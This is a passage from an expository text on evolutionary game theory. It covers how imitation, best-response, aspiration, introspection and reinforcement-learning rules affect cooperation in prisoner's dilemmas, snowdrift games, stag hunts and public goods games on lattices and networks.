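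A small cluster with a straight side can therefore take over the whole lattice. Roca and colleagues found that a two-by-three block of cooperators is enough when everyone has eight neighbours. A random population of 10,000 in which one third cooperate contains about 27 such blocks, so the outcome under unconditional imitation was almost the same whether one third, one half or two thirds cooperated at the start.

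Under proportional imitation the border becomes uneven and the cooperators' advance stalls, although the same border would cross the lattice under unconditional imitation. Suppose S = 0 and T = 1.5, so that border cooperators earn 5 and border defectors 4.5. With the normaliser Φ at its minimum of 12, each border defector switches with probability 0.016 per step, so one of them will usually switch well before its neighbours do. This new cooperator has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours and earn 6, as much as the highest-earning cooperator next to them, so they do not switch. The new cooperator switches back by copying one of them with probability 0.0625 per step.

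An uneven border can also help cooperators if most people imitate unconditionally. *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009) describes simulations of a prisoner's dilemma with S = −0.7 and T = 1.1, in which people follow either unconditional or proportional imitation at random. At a straight border with eight neighbours, cooperators earn 2.9 and defectors 3.3, so unconditional imitators do not switch to cooperation. Proportional imitation slowly roughens the border by occasionally turning a defector in front of it into a cooperator. The defectors beside this new cooperator then earn 4.4, but they have a cooperating neighbour who earns 4.6. Those who imitate unconditionally copy that neighbour, and the row fills with cooperators. Intermediate mixtures of the two rules therefore let cooperation spread in prisoner's dilemmas where it would otherwise have stalled.

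### Clusters and triangles

Clusters also grow under proportional imitation, but more slowly and in fewer games. In a stag hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, hunting stag earns more than hunting hare only if more than 65% of players hunt stag, so a well-mixed population that starts half and half ends up hunting hare. Roca and colleagues simulated this game on a lattice where each player has eight neighbours. Isolated stag hunters soon disappeared, but others happened to have mostly stag hunters as neighbours. Stag hunting earned more there, and these clusters grew until they covered the lattice.

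In the snowdrift game, crowding instead lowers the share of cooperators. Switching stops when the share of cooperators around individuals reaches x*, the share at which both strategies earn the same. Because cooperators crowd together, this local share is higher than the share in the whole population, so the overall share ends up below x*.

Triangles in the network help clusters of cooperators grow, because somebody who copies a cooperator is then probably linked to other cooperators too. The clustering coefficient is the probability that two neighbours of the same individual are also neighbours of each other. It is 0 on the lattice with four neighbours, 0.4 with six and 0.43 with eight. Roca and colleagues found that the lattice with four neighbours gave nearly the same results as a random network, while results on the other two differed strongly from those on random networks. Randomly rewiring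 about 1% of the links hardly changed the results, because most triangles remained, but it made clusters spread faster.

The table shows how a lattice with eight neighbours changes cooperation compared with a well-mixed population, when half the individuals cooperate at the start.

| Rule | Stag hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | much more | somewhat less | almost no change |
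| Imitation-with-self | slightly more | little change | little change |
| Unconditional imitation | almost everyone cooperates | more | more |
| Best response | no change | no change on average | no change |

Only unconditional imitation produced substantial cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The lattice helped in the stag hunt under all three imitative rules.

### Hubs, and whether payoffs are added or averaged

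Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco (2005) found much more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links, than on lattices.

Szabó and Fáth explain this with two linked hubs, one cooperating and one defecting, each with 49 other neighbours. Half of these neighbours cooperate at first. T is 1.5, and S and the payoff for mutual defection are 0. The cooperating hub earns about 25 and the defecting hub about 38. Both earn much more than their less connected neighbours, who therefore tend to copy them. If four fifths of each hub's neighbours eventually use the hub's strategy, the cooperating hub earns 39, while the defecting hub has few cooperators left to exploit and earns only 16. The defecting hub is then likely to copy the cooperating hub.

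The argument holds only if hubs earn more because they play more games. If everyone's payoff is averaged over their neighbours, the cooperating hub starts with about 0.5, while an individual with only two neighbours, both cooperating, earns 1. Szabó and Fáth report simulations by Zhi-Xi Wu and colleagues in which averaging removed most of the gain in cooperation. Cutting the links between hubs also made cooperation collapse.

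Roca and colleagues found that hubs promote cooperation mainly in the snowdrift game, where S is positive and a cooperator gains from every additional neighbour, even a defector. When S is negative, each defecting neighbour lowers a cooperating hub's payoff. Hubs increased cooperation in snowdrift games under several rules, but their effect in other games depended on the rule. Under unconditional imitation, hubs reduced cooperation in stag hunts. In prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation was highest on random networks where the number of neighbours varied only moderately.

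### Best response almost removes the effect of the network

In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) simulated best response to the neighbours' last choices on lattices, random networks, small-world networks and scale-free networks. When half the players started as cooperators, all of these networks gave practically the same result as a well-mixed population.

This is unsurprising in the harmony game and the prisoner's dilemma, because one strategy is the best reply whatever the neighbours do. In the snowdrift game, an individual with eight neighbours cooperates if fewer than 8x* of them do. Since the number of cooperating neighbours is a whole number, the share of cooperators changes in steps as the payoffs change. It is above the well-mixed value for some payoffs and below it for others, but the differences cancel on average. Marko Sysi-Aho and colleagues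 had observed these steps in 2005 in the same snowdrift games that Hauert and Doebeli studied. In their simulations, the lattice reduced cooperation at low T and raised it at high T, the reverse of the result for proportional imitation.

Lattices do matter for best responders in stag hunts that start with unequal shares. Take S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, where hunting stag pays if more than 43% do it. Starting from one third, a well-mixed population ends up hunting hare. On the lattice with eight neighbours, a hare hunter at a straight border has three neighbours who hunt stag. It stays with hare because that earns 0.6, while switching would earn 3 − 5 × 0.6 = 0. A stag hunter at the border also stays, because it earns 3.2 and would earn 1 by switching. But if the border has a step in it, the hare hunter in the corner of the step has four neighbours of each kind. It switches to stag, which raises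 its payoff from 0.8 to 1.6. The step then moves along the border until the row is full, and the stag hunters advance.

A border with a step advances if S > T − 1, that is, if hunting stag is risk-dominant. The stag convention can then take over a lattice even if a well-mixed population with the same starting shares would abandon it. The effect was weaker on random and scale-free networks, and Roca and colleagues had no clear explanation for it there.

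### Revising in unison or one at a time

Nowak and May had all players revise their strategies at once. In 1993 Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that social systems seldom have a global clock. They reran Nowak and May's prisoner's dilemma on a 99 × 99 lattice that began as all cooperators except for one defector in the centre. Both strategies persisted in a symmetrical pattern when everyone revised at once, but everyone defected within about a hundred generations when individuals revised one at a time.

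Some of Nowak and May's patterns exist only because individuals revise simultaneously. With S = 0, a lone defector among cooperators earns 8T, more than anyone else, so all eight neighbours copy it at once. The nine defectors now mostly meet each other, and none earns more than 5T. If T is below 7/5, this is less than the 7 earned by a cooperator who touches only one defector, so the block shrinks back to a single defector and the cycle repeats. According to Szabó and Fáth, such blinking patterns do not occur under the Fermi rule when individuals revise one at a time. Cluster borders also become irregular, which favours defectors.

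Huberman and Glance were right about their game, but their result holds only for a limited range of rules and games. Under proportional imitation, Roca and colleagues found practically the same results, and even the same course over time, with synchronous and asynchronous updating. Under unconditional imitation, the important differences were mostly in snowdrift games with T above 5/3 and S below about 0.3, close to the game that Huberman and Glance had used. Huberman and Glance also found that cooperation recovered if individuals revised one at a time but used out-of-date payoffs, and that it recovered more with longer delays.

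Whether individuals update at the same time matters more when they can cooperate with any probability. The simulation website EvoLudo shows a snowdrift game in which a well-mixed population cooperates about 30% of the time. On a lattice, the average falls to about 10% if everyone updates at once, but the lattice promotes cooperation if individuals update one at a time.

If everyone revises at once by best response in a snowdrift game, a population of cooperators all become defectors, then all switch back in the next step. An average over the last 1,000 steps would then show 50% cooperation and hide the oscillation. Roca and colleagues avoided this by letting each individual revise with probability 0.1 per step. A probability of 0.01 and one-at-a-time updating gave virtually identical results.

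Another easily overlooked choice is whether individuals also play against themselves, as they do in Nowak and May's model. When S = 0, self-play raises a border cooperator's payoff from 5 to 6, so the border advances for T up to 2 instead of 5/3. The textbook chapter *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid* adds options for self-play, one-at-a-time updating and random errors to a lattice model, so readers can check whether cooperation survives each change.

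### Noise under the Fermi rule

Under the Fermi rule, individuals sometimes copy a lower earner, and a moderate amount of this noise can help cooperation. Szabó and Fáth report simulations of a prisoner's dilemma with S = 0 on a lattice with four neighbours, in which individuals revised one at a time. With noise K = 1/β set to 0.4, cooperators survived up to T = 1.073. This limit falls towards 1 as K approaches zero or becomes very large. At T = 1.03, cooperators survived only if K was between 0.084 and 1.15, or β between about 0.9 and 12. Strengthening selection by raising β at this T therefore first helps cooperation and then eliminates it.

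Without noise, cooperation survives only if triangles connect the whole network, as in the kagome lattice, where each individual has four neighbours and belongs to two triangles that share only that individual. Suppose that the three members of one triangle cooperate and everyone else defects. Each cooperator earns 2, and each neighbouring defector earns T. One of these defectors copies the cooperator next to it. The third member of their triangle still defects and now earns 2T, while the original cooperator earns 3. If T is below 3/2, the last defector switches too, forming a new triangle of cooperators from which cooperation can spread further. The ordinary lattice with four neighbours has no triangles, and cooperation disappears there as K goes to zero.

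For the lattice with four neighbours and no noise, the pair approximation of the earlier sections predicts that cooperators can survive up to T = 2, but in simulations they cannot survive above T = 1. Approximations that follow larger groups of neighbouring sites come closer to the simulations.

The lattice had weaker effects when Roca and colleagues lowered β from 10 to 0.01. At β = 10 the results resembled those for proportional imitation. The straight border with S = 0 and T = 1.5 shows why the effects weaken. A border defector earning 4.5 who picks a cooperator earning 5 copies it with probability 0.99 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1, 0.51 at β = 0.1 and 0.501 at β = 0.01. At low β people copy neighbours almost regardless of payoff, so strategies drift across the lattice before a payoff advantage has much effect on the neighbourhood where it arose, and tight clusters do not form. The effect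 of hubs on scale-free networks also weakened as β fell.

### How errors show in the output

Runs that are too short do the most harm where clusters grow slowly. Hauert's *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (2002) reports results for several rules after 48 steps on a 51 × 51 lattice, and concludes that the effect of space hardly depends on the rule. Roca and colleagues found that populations of this size need runs of well over 1,000 steps under rules that involve chance. In the stag hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, a border defector under proportional imitation switches about once every 32 steps, so a straight border can advance by only a row or two in 48 steps.

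Hauert kept the runs short so that clusters would not grow around the lattice and meet themselves. Roca and colleagues reply that a larger lattice would solve this problem. Short runs produce intermediate shares of cooperators near the line between full cooperation and full defection, and this line moves with longer runs.

Intermediate shares can also come from averaging over runs that end differently. With best response and one third stag hunters at the start, the average final share of stag hunters was between 0 and 1 in some stag hunts on the lattice with eight neighbours. In many of these runs everyone ended up hunting stag, while in others the borders of all clusters got stuck, so the average looked like coexistence. A histogram of the final shares distinguishes such a mix of outcomes from runs that all end at similar intermediate shares. Stuck runs became very rare when Roca and colleagues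 enlarged the lattice.

A single point that stands out from a smooth curve may result from a tie between payoffs. Under unconditional imitation with S = 0, the results change abruptly at values of T where a defector and a cooperator can earn the same payoff. At T = 1.4, for example, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 7, which a cooperator can also earn. Roca and colleagues found an isolated jump there and checked it by also simulating T = 1.3999 and T = 1.4001. Between the values of T that produce ties, the outcome does not depend on T, so the correct curve has steps.

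Near the value of T at which cooperators die out, random fluctuations can distort the results. Under the Fermi rule, the share of cooperators falls towards zero in proportion to the distance from this threshold raised to the power 0.58, and its fluctuations grow. A small population can lose its last cooperators where a larger one would keep them, so a threshold measured on a small lattice tends to be too low. If the measured threshold rises on a larger lattice, the original lattice was too small. Szabó and Fáth wrote in 2007 that measuring shares of about 1% accurately could take several weeks on a personal computer.

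## Using rules that judge one's own payoff or options

Most of the rules so far require people to see what others earn. Often they cannot, and sometimes the information would mislead them, because a neighbour in a better position earns more from the same choice. Aspiration updating and introspection do not need this information. Under aspiration updating, people change strategy when their own payoff falls short of a target. Under introspection, they consider what another strategy would have earned them.

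### What people need to know

Some animals seem to use targets. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics*, cite bumblebees, which usually try another flower on the same plant if the last one held more than a certain amount of nectar, and otherwise leave. In the standard model with two strategies, someone with payoff π and target α switches to the other strategy with probability

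1/(1 + exp(−β(α − π))).

This is the Fermi rule with the target in place of another person's payoff. People need to know only their own payoff.

Under introspection, a person picks another strategy at random and works out the payoff π′ it would have earned if everybody else had acted as they did. The person then adopts it with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(π′ − π))).

This rule requires more knowledge, because people must know the game's payoffs and enough about others' choices to calculate π′. It resembles direct pairwise comparison, except that people sometimes switch to a worse strategy. With two strategies, it leads to the same long-run behaviour as logit choice with noise η = 1/β.

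In a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, a defector with two cooperators among its four neighbours earns 2.5 on average and would have earned 1.5 by cooperating. At β = 1, it switches with probability 0.27 under introspection. Under aspiration updating, it switches with probability 0.62 if its target is 3 and 0.38 if its target is 2. If all four neighbours cooperated, the probability under introspection would still be 0.27, because cooperating always lowers its payoff by 1. Under aspiration updating with a target of 3, the probability would fall to 0.12, because the defector's payoff of 5 would exceed its target.

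Both rules are innovative, so a population never gets stuck with a single strategy, even without mutation. Takeover probabilities are therefore meaningless here, and the natural measure of success is the long-run average share of cooperators.

### Weak selection: a condition without the target

Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, calculated this average for a well-mixed population under weak selection. With a, b, c and d defined as for the structure coefficient σ, strategy A is more common than strategy B if

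a + b > c + d.

The condition for A to be more common under aspiration updating does not depend on the aspiration level or the population size. In the example by Antal and colleagues with payoffs 10, 3, 11 and 1, copying makes A more common only in populations of 19 or more. Aspiration updating makes A more common at any population size, since 10 + 3 is larger than 11 + 1.

If payoffs had no effect, everyone would switch equally often from either strategy, so each person would use A half the time, independently of the others. Weak selection slightly favours the strategy that earns more against such opponents, where A earns (a + b)/2 on average and B earns (c + d)/2. A higher target makes everyone switch more often, but to first order it affects users of both strategies equally.

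In games between two players, this condition agrees with the one for copying once the population is large. In larger groups the two can disagree. Suppose n people play together, and let Gₖ be the gain from using A instead of B when k of the other n − 1 people use A. Du and colleagues compare two conditions for A to be the more common strategy:

- aspiration updating: the sum of C(n − 1, k) × Gₖ over all k is positive, where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n − 1
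- copying by pairwise comparison: the plain sum of Gₖ is positive.

The weights differ because people who decide independently mostly form mixed groups, whereas copying gives groups of every composition equal weight.

One example is a public goods game with a threshold. Each of ten people has an endowment of 1, and cooperators invest theirs. If at least m people invest, the total invested is multiplied by r and shared among all ten, and defectors also keep their endowment. Otherwise everybody ends up with nothing.

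| Investors needed (m) | Copying favours cooperation if r is above | Aspiration updating favours it if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9.65 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.32 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.73 |

When seven investors are needed, a person's own investment is decisive if exactly six of the other nine invest. This happens in 84 of the 512 equally likely combinations, so this case has a large effect under aspiration updating. In the snowdrift game for groups, a cooperator is decisive only if nobody else cooperates, which is rare when everyone is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In groups of five, cooperation is more common than defection under copying if b/c exceeds 2.28, but under aspiration updating only if b/c exceeds 6.2. In groups of ten, the thresholds are 2.93 and 102.

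### Networks and individual differences

Networks strongly affect copying, but under weak selection they do not affect which strategy aspiration updating favours. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, proved that the condition a + b > c + d determines the favoured strategy on every network, including those with unequal numbers of neighbours and links of different strengths. This remains true even if each person has a different target and a different function for turning dissatisfaction into a switching probability. As explained above, people who ignore payoffs decide independently, wherever they are on the network, so strategies do not cluster and the structure coefficient σ is 1.

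Their simulations used 1,000 people on random, regular and scale-free networks, each with three ways of assigning strengths to the links. With b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, strategy A should become the more common one when a exceeds 6, and it did in all nine cases. They also calculated this threshold for all 112 connected networks of six people. Under copying, the threshold changed when a single person used a different function, while under aspiration updating it stayed at 6 even when all six people used different ones.

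This robustness works against cooperation. In the donation game, the condition becomes −2 × cost > 0, which is never true. Death-birth updating can favour cooperation on a network where everyone has four neighbours, but no network helps if people judge their payoffs against a common or personal target.

Cooperators can outnumber defectors if the target depends on the strategy. Strategy A is then more common than B if a + b > c + d − 2(α_B − α_A), where α_A and α_B are the targets of people using A and B. In the donation game, cooperators make up more than half of the population if defectors' target exceeds cooperators' target by more than the cost of cooperating. As with Wang's stubborn cooperators, the model does not explain why people would differ in this way.

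In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Population Games With an Aspiration-Based Learning Rule*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a different aspiration rule, in which satisfied people tend to cooperate and dissatisfied people tend to defect, whatever they did before. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, this rule led to more cooperation than other aspiration rules. The rule has a built-in bias toward cooperation, since satisfied defectors tend to become cooperators.

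Zhou and colleagues (2018) showed that when people use different switching functions, a strategy's average share is the weighted average of its shares in the corresponding uniform populations. In the donation game with c = 1 and β = 0.1, people cooperate 48.8% of the time if they all use the formula above. They cooperate 47.7% of the time if they all switch less readily, with probability 1/(1 + 10 exp(−β(α − π))). If half the population uses each function, 48.2% cooperate. Zhou and colleagues report that the same result holds under strong selection in public goods games.

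### Strong selection: the target and the starting point matter

Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*, studied a large well-mixed population at all selection intensities. Their prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with a benefit of 1.5 and a cost of 0.5. If a share x of the population cooperates, defectors earn 1.5x and cooperators earn 1.5x − 0.5. Under the strongest selection, people switch whenever they earn less than their target and never otherwise. The final share of cooperators follows directly:

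| Target | 10% cooperate at first | 50% at first | 90% at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| −0.2 | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a target of −0.6, everyone is always satisfied, so nobody switches. With a target of 0.3, cooperators are dissatisfied if fewer than 53% of people cooperate, and defectors if fewer than 20% do. A population that starts with 50% cooperators therefore loses them until it reaches 20%, where defectors start to switch back. One that starts at 90% stays there because both groups earn enough. With a target of 0.9, everyone is dissatisfied at an even split and keeps switching. The population settles at half cooperators if people revise one at a time. If they all revised at once, the share of cooperators would jump back and forth between its starting value and 100% minus that value.

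So a higher target can produce more cooperation here, but only because defectors who miss it switch strategies. The same mechanism can stop cooperation from spreading even when everyone would benefit from more of it. In a harmony game with S = T = 0.5, cooperators always earn 0.5 more than defectors. If the target is 0.2 and 10% cooperate at first, defectors switch until 40% of people cooperate. The remaining defectors then earn 0.2, which meets their target, so they stop switching.

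A little noise removes the dependence on the starting point, but this may take a very long time. In simulations with low noise, the population still looked frozen after each person had about 200 chances to revise, the length of a typical experiment. Much later, cooperation fell to a level that did not depend on the starting point and was higher when the target was higher.

The weak-selection condition is therefore a poor guide to populations that respond strongly to payoffs. In simulations of 100 people by Du and colleagues, however, it still predicted the more common strategy under stronger selection in three kinds of group game with a target of 1. In the 2021 paper, Zhou and colleagues warn that their own result may not apply under stronger selection.

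### Targets that adapt

People who get used to a payoff may come to expect it. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied two people who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and adjust their target payoffs based on what they receive. If the targets adapt slowly and are only rarely disturbed at random, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run.

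Cooperation is less successful in a large population whose members meet a new partner each time. Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999) gave everyone the same target, which follows a statistic such as the average payoff. If people respond strongly enough to dissatisfaction, a constant share of them cooperates, always less than half.

A simple version shows why. Suppose the target always equals the average payoff, and people switch at a rate equal to their shortfall. Two cooperators who meet are satisfied, while two defectors who meet earn less than average and may switch to cooperation. A cooperator who meets a defector is even more dissatisfied. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, adding up these switches gives

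dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3 − 8x),

so the population settles at 37.5% cooperators. Defectors who meet each other keep the supply of cooperators going.

On a lattice, adapting targets can also spread dissatisfaction. Under *win-stay-lose-learn*, only dissatisfied individuals learn from their neighbours. According to *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner’s dilemma game*, individuals who keep changing strategy make their neighbours' payoffs fluctuate. The neighbours raise their targets when payoffs are high, then become dissatisfied when payoffs fall. Once dissatisfaction reaches cooperators in exposed positions, defectors spread quickly.

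### Why copying cannot take cooperation above one half

In some games cooperating raises one's own payoff and still leaves one behind everybody who defects. Take a public goods game in which four people can each contribute 1 and the multiplier is 6. Each contribution returns 6/4 = 1.5 to the person who made it, a gain of 0.5 whatever the others do. But defectors receive the same share of the pool without paying, so in any mixed group they earn 1 more than contributors:

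| Contributors | Contributor earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5 | – |

Someone who copies successful people compares only the payoffs within a row, which always differ by 1, whereas someone considering their own options compares a defector's payoff with a contributor's payoff one row down, for example 3 with 3.5.

*The Cooperation Ceiling* proves that this difference limits cooperation under a class of copying rules that includes the Moran process and the Fermi rule. If every defector earns more than every cooperator in every mixed state, and mutation is equally likely to produce either strategy, then the long-run average share of cooperators is at most one half. The proof compares the actual process with one in which everybody earns the same:

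1. In any mixed state, replace all payoffs by that of the lowest-earning defector. Cooperators' payoffs rise and those of the other defectors fall or stay the same. Switches to cooperation therefore become more likely and switches to defection become less likely, so the actual process moves towards cooperation less readily than the one with equal payoffs.
2. With equal payoffs, the process would be the same if the two strategies exchanged names. In the long run each is therefore used half the time.
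3. With equal payoffs, starting with additional cooperators never leads to less cooperation later. One can therefore run the two processes side by side, using linked random draws, so that the actual process never has more cooperators than the other. Its long-run average cannot exceed one half either.

The theorem's main condition is strict. It fails on networks where a cooperator among cooperators can earn more than a defector among defectors, so the theorem does not rule out the success of death-birth updating there. The condition also fails if the four people belong to a larger population that forms new groups of four at random. With a multiplier of 6, contributors in a population of more than ten then earn more on average than defectors, and copying favours them too. The theorem's limit applies to people who compare themselves with members of their own group.

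### The same game under introspection

At β = 2, a defector in the four-person game would gain 0.5 by contributing and switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. A contributor would lose 0.5 by defecting and switches with probability 0.27. Each person therefore contributes 73% of the time in the long run.

Under the Fermi rule, the gap of 1 makes every γ in the fixation formula equal to exp(2). With rare mutation, the whole population contributes for a fraction 1/(1 + exp(6)) of the time, or 0.25%. The average payoff is about 0.01 per person, compared with 3.66 under introspection. More frequent mutation raises the share of contributors under copying, but never above one half.

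The advantage of introspection for cooperation depends on the multiplier:

| Multiplier | Introspection, β = 2 | Fermi rule, β = 2 | Moran process, fitness 1 + payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 0.25% | 9% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.25% | 20% |
| 6 | 73% | 0.25% | 27% |
| 8 | 88% | 0.25% | 31% |

When the multiplier is below the group size of four, people get back less from their own contribution than they put in, and introspection leads mostly to defection. In this example, introspection still produces more cooperation than copying, but the level falls quickly as selection gets stronger. At β = 10 and a multiplier of 2, less than 1% of people contribute under introspection, and practically nobody does under the Fermi rule with rare mutation. The Fermi rule gives the same result for every multiplier, because contributors and defectors receive equal shares of the pool.

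Aspiration updating can also lead more than half of players to contribute when the multiplier is above the group size, but the share depends on the target. With a multiplier of 6, β = 2 and no mutation, 63% of players contribute when the target is 3. When the target is 6, only 50.3% do, because everyone is dissatisfied most of the time.

*The Cooperation Ceiling* checked these patterns in groups of two to eight people with unequal contributions. Cooperation did not exceed one half in any of the 56,000 parameter combinations for the Moran process and the Fermi rule. Under introspection, it exceeded one half in 90% of the combinations with a multiplier above the group size and in none of those with a multiplier below it. In simulations with up to 100 people, cooperation still exceeded one half under introspection but not under the copying rules, and the advantage of aspiration updating became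 very small.

A group may also contain some members who use introspection and others who follow the Moran process. In a group of eight with a multiplier above eight, cooperation exceeded one half once enough members used introspection. More members had to use introspection when copying responded more strongly to payoffs.

### Unequal players

If the costs of cooperating differ, people who copy others can adopt strategies that are wrong for them. Couto, Giaimo and Hilbe introduced introspection dynamics for such asymmetric games in 2022, and Couto and Pal extended it to larger groups in 2023. Under this rule, each person compares their own payoffs from two strategies, so the comparison correctly accounts for differences in wealth or productivity.

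In general, finding the long-run behaviour of N people with two strategies means solving a system of 2ᴺ equations, which is over a million for 20 people. Couto and Pal found that the calculation becomes simple if each person's gain from switching does not depend on what the others do. In the long run, each person then plays each strategy with a fixed probability, independently of the others. The donation game and the public goods game have this property, but the stag hunt does not, because hunting stag is better only if the other person does too.

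Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, extended the result to include mutation and people who respond to payoffs with different strength. Without mutation, person i contributes to a public goods game with probability

1/(1 + exp(βᵢaᵢ(1 − rᵢ/N))),

where aᵢ is the size of the person's contribution, rᵢ the multiplier that applies to it and βᵢ the person's selection intensity. The group's average is the mean of these probabilities. If everyone has rᵢ = 6, aᵢ = 1 and βᵢ = 2 in a group of four, this gives the 73% above.

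In one example, three people have multipliers of 1, 3 and 9, contributions of 1, 2 and 3, and β = 2. At each revision, a person has a 10% chance of randomly switching to cooperation and a 10% chance of randomly switching to defection. The three contribute 27%, 50% and 90% of the time, respectively. The second person is indifferent between contributing and not contributing because their multiplier equals the group size. Increasing the size of a person's contribution makes them contribute more often if their multiplier is above the group size and less often if it is below.

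Foster and colleagues also show that the effect of mutation depends on whether it is biased. Equal mutation rates in both directions pull every player's frequency of contributing towards one half but leave the threshold at rᵢ = N. If mutation is biased towards cooperation, a player can contribute more than half the time even though contributing lowers their payoff. A modeller who finds high cooperation under introspection should therefore check the mutation rates before attributing it to the payoffs.

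### How strongly should people respond to payoffs?

So far the modeller has chosen β. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let it evolve. Pairs of people play a game many times and revise their strategies by introspection, each with a fixed β. People who earn more on average then leave more offspring, who inherit their β with small mutations. A higher β makes people better at finding the profitable strategy, so one might expect β to keep rising.

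In most prisoner's dilemmas, the player who is more sensitive to payoffs (has the higher β) defects more often and earns more than the other player. But as everyone becomes more sensitive to payoffs, defection spreads and the average payoff falls. There are exceptions in which the temptation to exploit a cooperator is small.

In many snowdrift games, β stops rising at a finite value. Suppose someone who shovels alone earns 0.1 while their partner earns 1.5, two shovellers earn 1 each, and both people earn 0 if neither shovels. A person with β = 2 is shovelling and a partner with β = 16 is not. The first person would lose only 0.1 by stopping, and does so with probability 0.45 at each revision. Once they stop, the partner would gain 0.1 by shovelling, and starts with probability 0.83. The less sensitive person is then in the better position and would lose 0.5 by shovelling again, which they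 do with probability only 0.27. In one snowdrift game, β settled at about 5.6 in a population that had started at zero.

Stag hunts in which hunting hare is risk-dominant can produce two types of players. In one example, the population first reached a payoff sensitivity of β ≈ 3, then split into a group that chose almost at random and a group that nearly always chose the best reply. The split raised average payoffs. Random choices sometimes bring a pair to the stag convention, which two sensitive players would rarely reach.

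Couto and colleagues found that a finite sensitivity can also evolve under four other learning rules, including two forms of reinforcement learning, though not always in the same games. Their model doesn't penalize players for thinking, so the noise persists only because it affects the other player. This effect is strongest in pairs, but finite sensitivities also evolved in some groups of three.

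## Using reinforcement learning as the updating rule

Reinforcement learners choose an action more often if it has given them high payoffs and less often if it has given them low ones, without seeing what anyone else earns. They build on past experience, whereas people using aspiration updating react only to their latest payoff. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller wrote a formula for reinforcement learning in the 1950s. Most recent work in evolutionary game theory uses a newer algorithm, Q-learning, which also takes future payoffs into account.

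### The Bush–Mosteller model

A player in this model cooperates with some probability and adjusts it after every round. The player compares its payoff with a target and divides the gap by the largest gap possible in the game, which gives a stimulus s between −1 and 1. If q was the probability of the action just taken, the new probability is

q + ℓs(1 − q) if s is positive, and q + ℓsq if s is negative,

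where ℓ is the learning rate, between 0 and 1.

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, studied two people who repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Both have a target of 2. If a player starts with a 50% chance of cooperating and ℓ is 0.5, one round has these effects:

| Outcome | Player's stimulus | New probability of cooperating |
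|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Both defect | −0.5 | 0.625 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | −1 | 0.25 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 1 | 0.25 |

Mutual defection disappoints both players, which makes them more cooperative. If both cooperate with probability p, then p changes by an average of ℓ(1 − p)(0.5 − p − p²) per round. This change is positive below p = 0.37 and negative above it, which suggests that the pair would settle at 37% cooperation.

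In the long run, however, both players always cooperate. At ℓ = 0.5, each round of mutual cooperation cuts a player's probability of defecting by a quarter, so a run of such rounds can go on forever. From p = 0.9, the chance that neither player ever defects again is 44%. If one does defect, both become less cooperative, but new runs of mutual cooperation begin until one lasts forever.

The time simulated pairs take to settle into cooperation depends on the learning rate, ℓ. At ℓ = 0.5, nearly all pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At ℓ = 1/16, their probability of cooperating was still close to 37% after two million rounds, so a simulation stopped there would miss the long-run result.

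Occasional mistakes can also change the outcome. With a target of 0.5, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy the players. If players start from p = 0.9 and make no mistakes, about 70% of pairs end in cooperation and 30% in defection. In simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues, only mutual defection appears to last when players make rare mistakes. A player who defects by mistake earns 4 and becomes less likely to cooperate. A player who cooperates by mistake earns 0, and both players become more likely to defect.

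### How reinforcement leads to the replicator equation

If the target is below every payoff, every payoff reinforces the action that produced it. The economist John Cross studied this case in 1973, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. After an action yields a payoff r, its probability q rises by r(1 − q), and the probabilities of all other actions are multiplied by 1 − r.

In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 6 gives 5/6 for mutual cooperation, 0 for an exploited cooperator, 1 for the defector who exploits it and 1/6 for mutual defection. If both players cooperate half the time, the four outcomes are equally likely. They change a player's probability of cooperating by 0.417, 0, −0.5 and −0.083 respectively, an average of −0.042.

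For any p, cooperation gains p × E_C(1 − p) on average and loses (1 − p) × E_D p, where E_C and E_D are the expected rescaled payoffs of cooperating and defecting. The difference is

p(1 − p)(E_C − E_D),

the right-hand side of the replicator equation for two strategies. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that the learning process converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit, in which players take ever smaller steps ever more often. In simulations by Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, learners whose steps were a thousandth of full size followed the equation closely.

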